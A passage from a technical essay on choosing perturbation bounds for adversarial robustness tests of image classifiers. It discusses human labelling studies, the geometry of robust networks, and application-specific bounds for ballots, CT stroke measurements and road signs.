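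Three raters are very few, and all belonged to the research group. They knew CIFAR-10 well and knew that the images had been attacked. The assumption about the remaining 7,371 images is also untested, although people would probably label most of them correctly.

The results on unaltered images matter more for interpreting the 90%. The paper reports that accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. If this means percentage points, people got about 89% of the originals right, and if it means a relative drop, about 85%. Either way, they misread 300 to 400 of these photographs without any attack. Those errors account for 3 to 4 of the 9.5 points by which the human score falls short of 100%, leaving about 6 points for the attack.

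The model scored 93.68% on unaltered photographs, so it had misclassified 632 of them before any attack. The standard test counts those as failures under attack, and some of the 727 invalid images may therefore have been hard to recognise from the start.

The validity rule could also have missed some label changes. If an image showed nothing recognisable and all four raters guessed at random, at least two would pick the original label about 5% of the time. One confident rater was also enough to make an image valid, even if the other three saw something else.

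Removing the invalid images makes the score fairer, but 79.49% is probably still too high. An attack needs only one change per photograph that fools the model. If the change it found makes a horse look like a dog, another change within the bound might still fool the model and leave the horse recognisable. Nobody searched for such changes. The model's score against label-preserving changes would be 80.98% if none of the 727 images had one that fooled it, and would stay at 73.71% if all of them did.

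Bartoldson and colleagues also didn't check the 7,371 images that the model classified correctly. AutoAttack searches for changes that alter the model's output, so it isn't designed to find an image that has changed from a horse to a dog but that the model still classifies as a horse. Tramèr and colleagues found many errors of this kind on digits, but the photograph study can't show how common they are at 8/255.

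A separate calculation in the paper gives a similar ceiling. The researchers trained models of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data, fitted a formula to the models' scores, and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power and perfect training data. This is close to the human score, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers extrapolated far beyond the models they had trained, and some of the human errors were on photographs that were already difficult before the attack.

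The study doesn't show how often the same thing happens in other robustness tests. The robust ImageNet models in *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, score between 26% and 64% at 4/255. ImageNet photographs are larger and more detailed than CIFAR-10 images, and the bound is half as big, so the CIFAR-10 correction can't be applied directly to those scores.

### Larger photographs and a length of 30

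For larger photographs, the strongest evidence that the change can alter the correct label comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They limited the L2 length of the change instead of the largest difference. Their pictures were 224 × 224 pixels and showed animals from nine groups, such as dogs, birds and crabs.

The researchers computed the changes with four versions of the same network, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at L2 bounds of 1, 3 and 10. Some changes only had to move the network's answer away from the original class, while others had to move it to a particular new class. 119 people recruited online saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose from nine buttons with no time limit. The researchers used trials with simple shapes to estimate how often people answered carelessly,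 and corrected the results for this.

Changes of length 30 from the robust network, which was trained on changes of length 3, led people to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. Changes of the same length from the ordinary network had almost no effect. When changes from the robust network targeted a particular class, people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

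People picked the attacker's chosen class in 60% of trials, which is better evidence of a changed label than their missing the original class in 90%. Someone who could make out nothing and guessed among nine groups would miss the original class 89% of the time, so the 90% could in principle come from unrecognisable images. But if the images had been unrecognisable, people would not have picked the attacker's chosen class in most trials.

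Gaziv and colleagues also moved each picture towards a real photograph of the chosen class, again by no more than 30. This had no noticeable effect on people's answers. The robust network's changes were therefore far more effective than blending in a picture of the target by the same amount.

A change of length 30 has a root-mean-square of 30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077 on the 0-to-1 scale, so a typical value changes by about 20 levels out of 255. The table compares this with other changes to a picture of the same dimensions.

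| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | L2 length | Typical change per value, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 4 levels | 6.1 | 4 |
| Every value moves by 8 levels | 12.2 | 8 |
| Limit in Gaziv and colleagues' main result | 30 | 20 |
| Every value moves by 32 levels | 48.7 | 32 |
| Typical difference between two ImageNet photographs | 130 | 85 |

Gaziv and colleagues call the change small because it is much shorter than the distance between two ordinary photographs, and because people can still recognise objects under random noise of that length. But it is large by the standards of robustness tests, at two and a half times the length of the longest change that 8/255 allows and almost five times the longest that 4/255 allows. People who can often spot noise of 8/255 would very likely notice a change like this, so "small" here can't mean invisible.

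The experiment therefore does not show that the usual ImageNet bound changes labels, though the paper suggests that weaker effects begin at smaller lengths. It ranks the networks by the length at which they could move more than 10% of answers to a chosen class. The best network's length is 9, or about 6 levels per value. This figure may be unreliable because two others in the ranking fall outside the range of lengths the paper says it used. For L-infinity changes, the researchers relied only on their own inspection of the pictures and judged the effects comparable.

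A fifth of a second is also too short a viewing time to establish a picture's correct label. Gaziv and colleagues report that the disruption was about the same at viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, so the effect doesn't depend on an extremely brief glimpse. But someone labelling photographs for a dataset can look for as long as they like, and might give some of the altered pictures their original labels.

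### Wrong answers in a brief glimpse

Time pressure can cause people to mislabel a photograph even when the correct label has not changed. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, deliberately used time pressure because people who can study a photograph make too few mistakes for a small effect to show up.

The researchers showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that interrupted further processing. Participants chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. The altered pictures had changes of up to 32/255, computed to fool ten ordinary networks at once. They added a layer to each network that imitated the blur in a person's peripheral vision, so that the attack could not rely on detail the eye would miss.

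Any noise of this strength might cause mistakes in such a short time, so as a control, the researchers turned the same noise upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept the noise's strength and texture, but it no longer lined up with the photograph's edges and shapes.

Elsayed and colleagues found that 29 of the 35 people in the cat-and-dog group were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on unaltered ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on pictures with the same noise turned upside down. The average effect was modest, with accuracy falling by less than ten percentage points.

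In another part of the experiment, neither answer was right. For example, participants might see an aeroplane with noise that pushed the networks towards "dog", and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They picked the attacker's class more often than chance. This is good evidence that the noise carried some information about dogs instead of just spoiling the picture, but the correct label was still "aeroplane".

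Elsayed and colleagues argued that they had fooled people and not changed the true class, because a person with unlimited time would generally still give the original label. A later test with unlimited time supports this for most pictures. People choosing between cat and dog made errors on 13.5% of pictures with the adversarial noise and 8.9% with the inverted noise. Some of the extra errors may have come from noise that covered an important part of the animal.

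The effect of a change also depends on the starting photograph. One of the paper's demonstrations uses a cat that already looks rather like a dog, and a change of 8/255 strengthens the resemblance. The experiment did not include this picture, and its typical pictures did not fool people who had unlimited time.

### A slight preference is not a new label

The test with unlimited time comes from *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). Three of its experiments, each with nearly 400 people, used changes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, which include the customary bounds. Participants looked at two altered versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked, then picked the one that looked more like a particular class.

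For example, someone might see two pictures of the same omelette, one altered to make networks classify it as a cat and the other altered toward a different class, and have to say which looked more like a cat. People picked the picture altered toward the class they were asked about more often than chance, by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 points in the other two. This preference grew with the size of the change.

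Even at 2 levels, people's choices differed reliably from chance. In the experiment with unrelated classes, they agreed with the networks 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the researchers had not used to make the changes agreed 85.3% of the time.

Participants must choose between two pictures that look almost identical, so even a very weak influence can change their answer. A rate of 52% means two more choices in every hundred than chance. Both pictures still show an omelette, so "omelette" is the correct label for each. Veerabadran and colleagues also asked people to classify single altered pictures, and the participants made relatively few mistakes even at 16 levels.

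In a robustness test, a preference in a forced choice therefore doesn't count as a changed label. If people agree that the omelette is still an omelette, a classifier that answers "cat" is wrong, even if people consistently find one version slightly more cat-like.

The slight preferences could still matter in other applications. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone might alter many photographs to affect people's impressions, such as how trustworthy a politician looks, though their experiments didn't test this.

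### The choice of answers

The list of answers people choose from can make them appear to agree with a machine. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) showed how much the list matters. Most of its pictures were artificial patterns that a network confidently labelled as familiar objects, rather than altered photographs, but the same problem applies to both.

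Dujmović and colleagues began with an earlier experiment in which people tried to guess a network's label for each of 48 patterns from a list of 48 labels. The earlier study reported that about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance, but a participant needed only two matches in 48 to count. The average participant agreed with the network on about 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% for guessing. They calculated that the original scoring method would have counted about 45% of people guessing without seeing the patterns as agreeing with the network.

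They then ran their own test with ten of the patterns and four possible answers for each. One group of 100 people chose between the network's label and three random ones, and agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. For another group of 100, the researchers replaced the random labels with ones that shared an obvious feature with the pattern. The network called one bright orange curve a volcano, so the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

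People in the first group were probably ruling out answers that didn't fit the colour or shape, which they could do without seeing a volcano. The network, by contrast, had chosen the same label from 1,000 classes with more than 99% confidence.

The same objection applies to experiments on photographs that offer only the original class and the attacker's class. Someone who thinks an altered cat now looks like a fox has to answer "cat" or "dog", and may pick "dog" because it looks more like a fox. The ten classes in the CIFAR-10 study and the nine in Gaziv and colleagues' study make this less likely, but neither study let people answer that they saw nothing recognisable. A good test of the correct label would offer that answer, along with several classes that look similar to the original and the target.

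### Why the source of the change matters more than its size

The size of the change can't explain these results. Elsayed and colleagues let every value change by up to 32 levels, and people usually kept the original label when they had enough time. Gaziv and colleagues' changes were typically 20 levels, yet people mostly gave a new label. The two experiments differed in many ways, but Gaziv and colleagues' study includes a much better controlled comparison, in which the photographs, the length of the change, the viewing time and the answer options were the same and only the network's training differed.

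Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. For each class, they consider all possible images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sample these images by starting with random noise and adjusting it step by step until the network's confidence exceeds 90%.

They then estimate how many independent directions the samples vary in. One of their measures is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances in each direction. If the samples have a variance of 1 in each of three directions and don't vary in any other, the result is 3² / 3 = 3. If all the variation is in one direction, the result is 1.

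A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so it can change in 3,072 directions. For an ordinary network, the samples from each class varied in about 3,060 of these directions. For the most robust networks they varied in about 250, and real photographs of a single class varied in about 10.

A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to almost every image. Most points in a room are far from a particular wire, but every point is near smoke that fills the room. The set of images that an ordinary network labels "cat" extends this way, so it comes very close to any photograph of a dog. An attacker can therefore make the network label the dog photograph "cat" with a tiny change, and the changed image need not look anything like a cat to a person.

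Robust training removes many of these nearby images from the "cat" set. An attacker who wants the answer "cat" then has to change the image more, and in ways that the robust network still treats as signs of a cat. People use some of these signs too, such as the shape of an ear. This would explain why noise made to fool an ordinary network looks meaningless, while noise of the same length made to fool a robust network can show people a new animal.

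The samples fit this account. Samples from ordinary networks look like random noise. A few from the most robust networks are recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, but only in the classes whose samples varied in the fewest directions. Across the 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy also tended to produce samples that varied in fewer directions.

The measurements are less conclusive than the geometry suggests. Every search starts from random noise, which varies in all directions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. A fragile network becomes confident after only a small adjustment, so its samples keep most of the variety of the original noise. The figure of 3,060 may therefore partly be another measure of how easily the network is fooled, rather than an independent explanation for it.

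The comparison with people has a similar weakness. The figure of about 10 comes from photographs in a dataset, but people also recognise dogs in drawings, in odd colours and under heavy noise, so the set of images that people would call a dog must be much larger than the set that someone has photographed. This doesn't undermine the contrast between ordinary and robust networks, because Gaziv and colleagues' experiment supports it without counting directions.

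A network's design also matters, as well as whether it was trained to be robust. Veerabadran and colleagues made changes of 16 levels with two networks that were about equally accurate. One was a convolutional network, which builds up an image from small neighbouring patches. The other used self-attention, which lets distant parts of the image influence each other directly. When people had to choose which altered picture looked more like the target class, they chose the one from the self-attention network about 60% of the time. That network's changes also followed the edges of objects more closely.

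A test that measures only the size of the noise can therefore miss changes that matter to people. This problem grows as models become more robust. An attack at 8/255 on a fragile model will mostly produce photographs that people label as before, while the same attack on a robust model may succeed only by creating part of another animal. The share of invalid images depends on the model as well as the bound, so Bartoldson and colleagues' figure of 727 applies only to the model they attacked.

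### Robust models still disagree with people

A robust model's new answer cannot replace the human test. It presumably could if the model resisted all meaningless noise, because anything that changed the model's answer would then change people's answers too. But in the CIFAR-10 study, the model made 2,629 errors under attack, and most of the people saw the same wrong class in only about 284 of them, or 11%.

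In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on four robust ImageNet models, all trained at 4/255. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of the models confidently disagree. One model might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each picture.

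Each model matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. The other participants' majority answer predicted the same choices about 86% of the time, so the pictures were not simply too confusing to classify.

The result near 50% is less bad than it sounds, because the average across the four models had to be 50%. Each picture made two models give opposite answers, so whichever class a person chose matched exactly one of them. The experiment could still have shown that one model matched people's choices much more often than the others, but none did.

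A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust models that were not used to create the pictures. Their answers matched those of individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These models have much in common with human vision, but they are still a poor substitute for asking people about difficult pictures.

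## Setting the bound for a particular application

A tester can base the bound on a limit outside the image file instead of taking 8/255 from research on photographs. That limit might be the faintest mark a voter would notice on paper, the smallest difference in a scan that affects treatment, or the largest sticker someone could leave on a road sign. The tester then converts the limit to pixel values, accounting for the effects of the printer, scanner or camera. A mistake in this conversion can change the bound by a factor of fifty.

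### Ballots

Kamal and colleagues tested an attack in which a dishonest printer adds faint noise to ballots so that the software reading them counts a blank bubble as a vote. They trained four classifiers on 40 × 50 pixel greyscale images of blank bubbles, filled bubbles and ambiguous marks such as ticks, crosses and the dots left by a resting pen. The simplest was a support vector machine (SVM), a linear model with 2,001 parameters. The others were two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, and CaiT, a self-attention network with about 57 million parameters.

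Ballots had no customary bound, so the researchers based one on the judgment of six US election security experts. They computed noise with maximum differences of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 255 levels, printed it, and showed the experts examples. Each expert chose a strength that they considered undetectable for each of the four models. The most common of the 24 choices was 16 levels, or 16/255, and the researchers used it for every model.

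The main test used 1,000 bubbles that the classifiers read correctly, half blank and half filled. The researchers computed noise for each image, printed up to 96 bubbles on a page with an office laser printer, and scanned the pages. Another network cleaned up the scans before the classifiers read them.

| Model | Experts' choices, in levels | Accuracy on digital images at 16/255 | Accuracy after printing at 16/255 | Accuracy after printing at the most cautious expert's choice |
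|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 8 to 16 | 50.0% | 58.3% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 8 to 32 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | 16 to 32 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| CaiT | 4 to 8 | 50.0% | 54.0% | 99.9% |

A score of 50% typically means the model misread every blank bubble and no filled ones. For this attack, that is as bad as 0%, because the printer can only tamper with bubbles that voters have not filled in. All four models therefore failed completely on the digital images. After printing, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 made no errors, while the SVM and CaiT still misread most of the blank bubbles.

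Printing and scanning distorted the noise by about as much as the attack was allowed to add. For the L-infinity attack, the root-mean-square difference between the noise in the file and the noise in the scan was 0.062 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 16 levels. However, the amount of distortion does not predict which attacks still work after printing and scanning. A single-pixel attack was distorted least by this measure, but it fooled none of the models.

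The two perfect scores come from tests with one printer, one scanner and noise computed on the digital images. An attacker who accounted for the printing and clean-up steps when computing the noise might do better. VGG-16 and ResNet-20 scored only 97% to 98% on printed bubbles without any attack, so the tests with and without the attack probably used different images.

Using one bound for all four models hid a difference between them. No expert on the panel chose more than 8 levels for CaiT, so its score of 54% comes from noise that all of them would have expected people to notice. At 8/255, CaiT's accuracy after printing was 97.0%.

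The choice of distance also matters. The panel most often chose bounds of 20 for L1 and 2 for L2. At those bounds, L2 noise did the most damage, or tied for the most, to all four models on digital images. After printing, L1 noise did the most damage to VGG-16, ResNet-20 and CaiT, and L2 noise did the most to the SVM. An L1 bound of 20 lets an attacker change 20 of the 2,000 pixels from white to black, or every pixel by about 2.5 gray levels. Large changes to a few pixels may survive printing better than tiny changes to all of them.

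However, this ranking depends on where the panel set each bound. The L1 choices averaged 12.25, well below 20, and nobody chose more than 4 for CaiT. If the most cautious expert sets each model's bound, L2 noise does more damage after printing than L1 or L-infinity noise on VGG-16, ResNet-20 and CaiT. CaiT's accuracy falls to 81.3% under L2 noise. If all its errors are blank bubbles counted as votes, it miscounts about 37% of the blank bubbles. Its accuracy under L-infinity noise at the equivalent bound is 99.9%, so testing only with L-infinity noise would have missed an attack that every expert considered undetectable.

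Which expert to follow depends on what the tester wants to establish. Someone who claims that an attack would go unnoticed should use the smallest bound any expert chose. An election office deciding whether the software is safe should test up to the largest, 32/255, because many voters could also miss noise that one expert missed. At that bound, printed noise reduces ResNet-20's accuracy to 98.8% and VGG-16's to 96.0%, and both the SVM and CaiT misread half the bubbles.

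Six people are also too few to estimate how many voters would notice the noise. Even if all six missed it, up to 39% of people could still see it, at the 95% confidence level. The printer needs a much lower rate. If it alters 1,000 ballots and one voter in a hundred notices, about ten voters will notice in total, and a single complaint could start an investigation.

### CT scans and the range behind the pixel values

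A CT scanner measures how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays and reports the result in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale where air is −1000 and water is 0. Each point in a scan typically takes one of 4,096 possible values, from −1024 to 3071 HU, according to *Automated Computer-Aided Detection and Classification of Intracranial Hemorrhage*.

Most screens show only 256 shades of grey, so radiologists view a scan through a window. The software spreads a chosen range of values over the available greys and shows everything below the range as black and everything above it as white, as *A review of visualization techniques of post-mortem computed tomography data* explains. In *Comparison of image quality between a novel mobile CT scanner*, Andersson, Tamaddon and colleagues (2022) used a standard brain window of 0 to 80 HU.

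The developer of a classifier makes a similar choice when scaling the scan to values between 0 and 1. A bound of ε on the scaled values then allows a physical change of

ε × the width of the range, in HU.

The table applies this to several ranges. The lung, blood-vessel and chest windows come from *Quality-Gated CycleGAN with Frequency-Split Composition for Structure-Constrained Contrast-Like Enhancement*. The narrower brain window comes from Mellander Oxholm, Fransson and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of Posterior Fossa Image Quality Using Virtual Monoenergetic Reconstructions*, who also call it standard.

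| Range scaled to 0–1 | Width (HU) | Change allowed by 4/255 (HU) | Change allowed by 8/255 (HU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stored scale | 4,096 | 64 | 128 |
| Lung window | 1,500 | 24 | 47 |
| Blood-vessel window | 700 | 11 | 22 |
| Soft tissue of the chest | 400 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Brain window | 80 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Narrower brain window | 65 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

On the full scale, a bound of 8/255 allows a pixel to change by more than the width of the brain window. An attacker could turn any pixel in the displayed brain black or white and so replace the picture with a different one, which means no classifier could classify every image within the bound correctly.

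If the developer applies the brain window first, the same 8/255 allows only 2.5 HU, but that is still not negligible for brain tissue. *Brain Segmentation From Computed Tomography of Healthy Aging and Geriatric Concussion* cites one study with averages of 38.7 HU for grey matter and 31.8 HU for white matter, and another with 40.2 and 28.5 HU, so the two tissues differ by about 7 to 12 HU. An attacker who lowers grey matter by 2.5 HU and raises white matter by the same amount reduces a difference of 6.9 HU to 1.9 HU. Doctors use this difference because its loss is an early sign of stroke.

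Scaling also changes the implications of Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about data precision. If software converts the full scale to 8 bits, one level is 16 HU, which is more than the difference between grey and white matter, so a change of one level would be a serious loss of information. In the 80-unit window, one level is only about 0.3 HU. Most scans store whole units, so a change of one level would be lost in rounding if someone wrote it back to the original scan.

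Developers do not agree on a range. *Random Window Augmentations for Deep Learning Robustness in CT* (2025) reports wide variation even among programs that outline liver tumours, and suggests that poorly suited ranges may be common. The range can also vary within one collection. In the chest scans that *Quality-Gated CycleGAN with Frequency-Split Composition for Structure-Constrained Contrast-Like Enhancement* examines, the hospital had used a window 400 HU wide to export most scans of patients with lung clots, and windows 480 to 530 HU wide for the normal scans. A bound of 8/255 would allow a change of 12.5 HU in most of the scans with clots and 15 to 17 HU in the normal ones.

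Recent medical studies still use a bound from work on photographs. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) used 4/255 for CT, chest X-rays, ultrasound, retinal scans and tissue slides, citing Croce and colleagues' league table for photographs. Its robust CT model, which identifies organs, scored 73.7% on unaltered images and 67.9% under attack. The paper does not convert the bound to Hounsfield units (HU), but it would be 64 HU on the full scale and 6.3 HU in a 400-HU window.

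This matters little for Mouton and colleagues' question of whether networks learn useful patterns that people cannot interpret. They repeated part of the work at 8/255 and found the same overall trends. But a hospital could not use the 67.9% to judge how large an error in a scan the model would tolerate.

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) also gives its bounds only on scaled images. The researchers attacked a program for finding faint cylinders in scans of a plastic test object, and described a change of 0.01 as visually imperceptible. If the images were scaled from the full CT range, 0.01 is 41 HU, almost as much as the 45 HU contrast of the fainter cylinders. If they were scaled from a 400 HU window, it is 4 HU.

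### Deriving a bound for a head scan

A tester could base the bound for a head scan on the scanner's noise. Andersson and colleagues measured a noise standard deviation in brain tissue of about 2 HU on fixed scanners and 4 HU on a mobile one. *Effect of radiation dose reduction on image quality in adult head CT* reports about 3 HU at a standard dose. *Evaluation of radiation dose reduction in head CT using the half-dose method* reports that halving the dose in children raised the noise in the cerebrum from 3.3 to 4.3 HU. Near the base of the skull, where dense bone distorts the image, Mellander Oxholm and colleagues measured 4.5 HU.

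Comparing the standard deviation of the noise with an L-infinity bound is misleading, because a standard deviation describes typical values and L-infinity describes the largest one. In the 80-unit window, a standard deviation of 2 to 4.5 HU is equivalent to 6 to 14 levels, which makes 8/255 look like a reasonable allowance for noise. Suppose someone scans the same head twice, with noise of 3 HU each time. The differences between the scans have a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or 4.2 HU. If they follow a normal curve, about six of every 100,000 pixels will differ by more than 17 HU, so two ordinary scans of an unchanged head would be far outside a bound of 8/255, which is 2.5 HU.

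Yet the same bound allows an attacker to shift a whole region by 2.5 HU in one direction. Averaging over the region cancels most of the random noise but not the shift. With 100 independent pixels, noise of 3 HU per pixel leaves an uncertainty of only 0.3 HU in the average, and a shift of 2.5 HU is about eight times as large. Noise in neighbouring CT pixels is not fully independent, so the actual ratio is smaller, but a shift smaller than the noise in any one pixel can still change a measurement.

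A bound based on the medical decision avoids this problem. Brain tissue damaged by a stroke takes up water and absorbs fewer X-rays. *Novel advanced imaging techniques for cerebral oedema* describes a measure called net water uptake:

(1 − HU of the damaged area / HU of the same area on the other side) × 100%.

The review cites a study of 147 patients in which a cut-off of 11.5% identified those who had arrived within 4.5 hours of the stroke, with 98.6% sensitivity and 100% specificity. The cut-off can guide treatment if the time of the stroke is unknown.

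If the healthy side measures 35 HU, the cut-off is at 35 × 0.885, or 31.0 HU, a difference of 4.0 HU. An attacker can alter both sides, however. Suppose that both start at 35 HU and the attacker lowers one by b and raises the other by b. The measured uptake reaches the cut-off when

(35 − b) / (35 + b) = 0.885, which gives b ≈ 2.1 HU.

A bound meant to preserve this measurement therefore has to be below 2.1 HU, which is 6.8/255 in the 80-unit brain window and 0.13/255 on the full scale. With the usual bound of 8/255 in the brain window, the attacker could raise the reading from 0% to 13.4%, and a program that applied the rule correctly would still put the patient in the wrong group.

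Patients closer to the cut-off need a smaller bound. For someone with a true reading of 6%, b is only 1.0 HU, or 3.3/255 in the brain window, so even 4/255 is too large. As with the digits, the distance to the nearest change of label varies between images, so a tester can calculate it for each patient in the test set, or exclude patients near the cut-off and report how many were excluded.

Asking radiologists whether they can see the change would produce a different bound. *Feasibility and diagnostic accuracy of using brain attenuation changes on CT* notes that stroke damage is often invisible to the naked eye in the first few hours after symptoms begin, even though the values in the scan are already falling. What radiologists can see also depends on the display settings. Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, reports that narrowing the window from 80 to 8 HU raised the detection of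 acute strokes from 57% to 71%. In the narrower window, a change of 2.5 HU covers almost a third of the range from black to white.

Accidental errors can also be large enough to matter. *CT image quality over time* gives a recommended quality-control limit of 4 HU for the difference between regions in a scan of water. A scanner could pass that check with an error as large as the 4.0 HU difference at the cut-off, so a test for accidental errors should include smooth shifts of that size across the image as well as random noise.

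### Road signs

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign changes the sign itself, and a car's camera then takes many different pictures of it. There is no single original image from which to measure a pixel distance.

Distance changes how many pixels the sticker covers. If a camera's focal length equals the width of 1,000 of its pixels, the width in pixels of an object facing it is 1,000 times the object's actual width divided by its distance. A sign 75 cm wide therefore spans 15 pixels at 50 m and 75 pixels at 10 m, and a sticker 10 cm wide spans 2 pixels at 50 m and 10 at 10 m. Any finer pattern printed on the sticker blurs into an average colour until the car is close. Angle also matters, because a sign turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide.

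Lighting changes the size of the pixel difference. Suppose a sticker reflects 44% of the light and the paint around it reflects 40%. If the exposure is set so that a white surface just reaches 255, the sticker is about 7 levels brighter than the paint by the sRGB formula. In a quarter of the light, with the same exposure, the difference is about 4 levels. The camera also adds blur, noise and compression, and may adjust the exposure as the car moves.

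The tester therefore has to limit the physical change. The limits might cover the number and total area of the stickers, where on the sign they can go, and which colours a printer can produce. The tester also has to specify the range of distances, angles and lighting conditions in which the attack must work. Observers can help determine the largest sticker area that passers-by would leave alone.

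Wang and colleagues show how much the range of distances matters. Before testing commercial cars, they reproduced three published attacks on academic models. Their success rates were 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers, so faulty reproduction cannot explain why the attacks mostly failed on the cars.

The likely explanation is still the cars' memory of signs they have already detected. This memory makes real signs harder to hide but false signs easier to introduce, because an attack that introduces a false sign has to succeed only once. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from about 50% to 90% under the old measures to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Some design improvements that had seemed to add more than 20 percentage points added only about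 1.

A car travelling at 40 km/h covers the last 50 m before a sign in 4.5 seconds, and a camera recording 30 pictures a second takes 135 pictures in that time. If an attack hides the sign in 99% of pictures, and success in each picture is independent of the others, the probability that it hides the sign throughout the approach is 0.99¹³⁵, or about 26%. Under the same assumption, a false sign that the system detects in 1% of pictures would be detected at least once in about 74% of approaches. The real figures will differ, because consecutive pictures are similar and some systems may need several detections, but attacks that hide signs and attacks that create false ones need separate tests.

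Attackers can prepare for changing conditions too. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes varying the sign's image at random while computing the pattern, so the result does not depend on one exact view. The printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car system in real driving. Showing that a model is robust on still photographs would not rule out such an attack.

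A road test should measure the share of complete approaches in which the system fails, rather than the share of pictures. Establishing a low failure rate also takes many approaches. If a car reads the sign correctly in all 30 approaches, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Comparing ways to choose the number

The ballot and CT cases used three methods of choosing a bound: an expert panel, the sensor's noise and the smallest difference that matters to the task. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) proposes a fourth method, which sets the bound so that attacks succeed at a chosen rate.

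| Method | What determines the number | Suitable use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | What a few people notice in examples | A change has to get past a known kind of viewer | The panel may differ from the real viewers, and its answer applies only to the noise it saw |
| Sensor noise | How much repeated images of the same thing vary | Testing accidental variation | Coordinated changes below the noise can still alter a measurement |
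| Smallest difference that matters | The point at which the right decision changes | Tasks with a measured cut-off | Many tasks have no such cut-off, and some images are very close to it |
| Target success rate | How easily a chosen model fails | Comparing training methods at similar difficulty | The number changes with the model |

Gerlach and colleagues developed their method for decision trees, which classify an input by asking a series of questions about its values. Their data came from tables and similar sources, not images. They pointed out that researchers had chosen perturbation sizes for such data arbitrarily, and defined the success rate at a bound ε as

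η(ε) = 1 − (accuracy under attack at ε) / (ordinary accuracy).

Their program trains an ordinary random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. The program then picks a trial bound, uses an exact solver to check which test inputs an attacker could get misclassified within it, and adjusts the bound until the attacker's success rate is about 10%. The resulting bounds ranged from 0.00015 for a set of card-fraud records to 0.06, about 400 times as large, for a set of credit records.

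This procedure is less arbitrary than using the same number for every dataset, and it prevents a test from being so easy or so hard that all models get the same score. Gerlach and colleagues chose a low target partly because detectors would probably flag large changes. But the procedure does not include a detector or a human observer. It also does not estimate how much harm an error would do, so it counts harmless and disastrous mistakes equally. Nor does it check whether the perturbation has changed the correct label.

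A bound chosen using one model can also be unsuitable for another model of the same kind. In the paper's later comparison on the card-fraud data, an ordinary random forest with different settings had an accuracy of 77% without an attack and 10% under attack at the chosen bound. The attack's success rate was therefore 87%, although the bound had been chosen to give a rate of 10%. On the census data, the success rate was about 1%.

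The 10% rule cannot measure visibility, as Kamal and colleagues' ballots show. For ResNet-20, the rule gives a bound below 4/255 on the digital images, because the attack succeeds on 60% of them at 4/255. After printing, the attack succeeds on 1.2% of images at 32/255 and 44% at 64/255, so the rule gives a bound between those two values. The bound is at least eight times as large after printing, although the bubbles, the model and the voters are the same. Noise of 64/255 would be twice the highest level that any expert on the panel considered undetectable.

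## Choosing a measure other than pixel difference

For some changes, no bound on maximum pixel difference is useful. If an image shows a vertical black line one pixel wide on a white page, shifting the whole image one pixel to the right changes some values from 0 to 255 and others from 255 to 0. The maximum pixel difference is then 255, although hardly anyone would notice the shift. A bound large enough to include this shift includes every image of the same dimensions.

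Pixel distances can also be too small to reflect a visible change. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out that blurring a picture changes its appearance a lot but results in only a small L2 distance from the original.

The visibility of a change in pixel values also depends on which colour channel is changed. *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) demonstrates this with a bright green patch whose red, green and blue values are 15, 240 and 15. The same random noise of up to 15 levels is visible when added to the green values but invisible when added to the blue ones. By the sRGB formula, raising green from 240 to 255 increases the patch's luminance by about 15%, while raising blue from 15 to 30 increases it by about 0.1%.

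### SSIM: comparing small windows

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, dates from 2004 and compares two images one small window at a time. For a window x in the original and the same window y in the altered image, the usual formula is

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] × [(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)].

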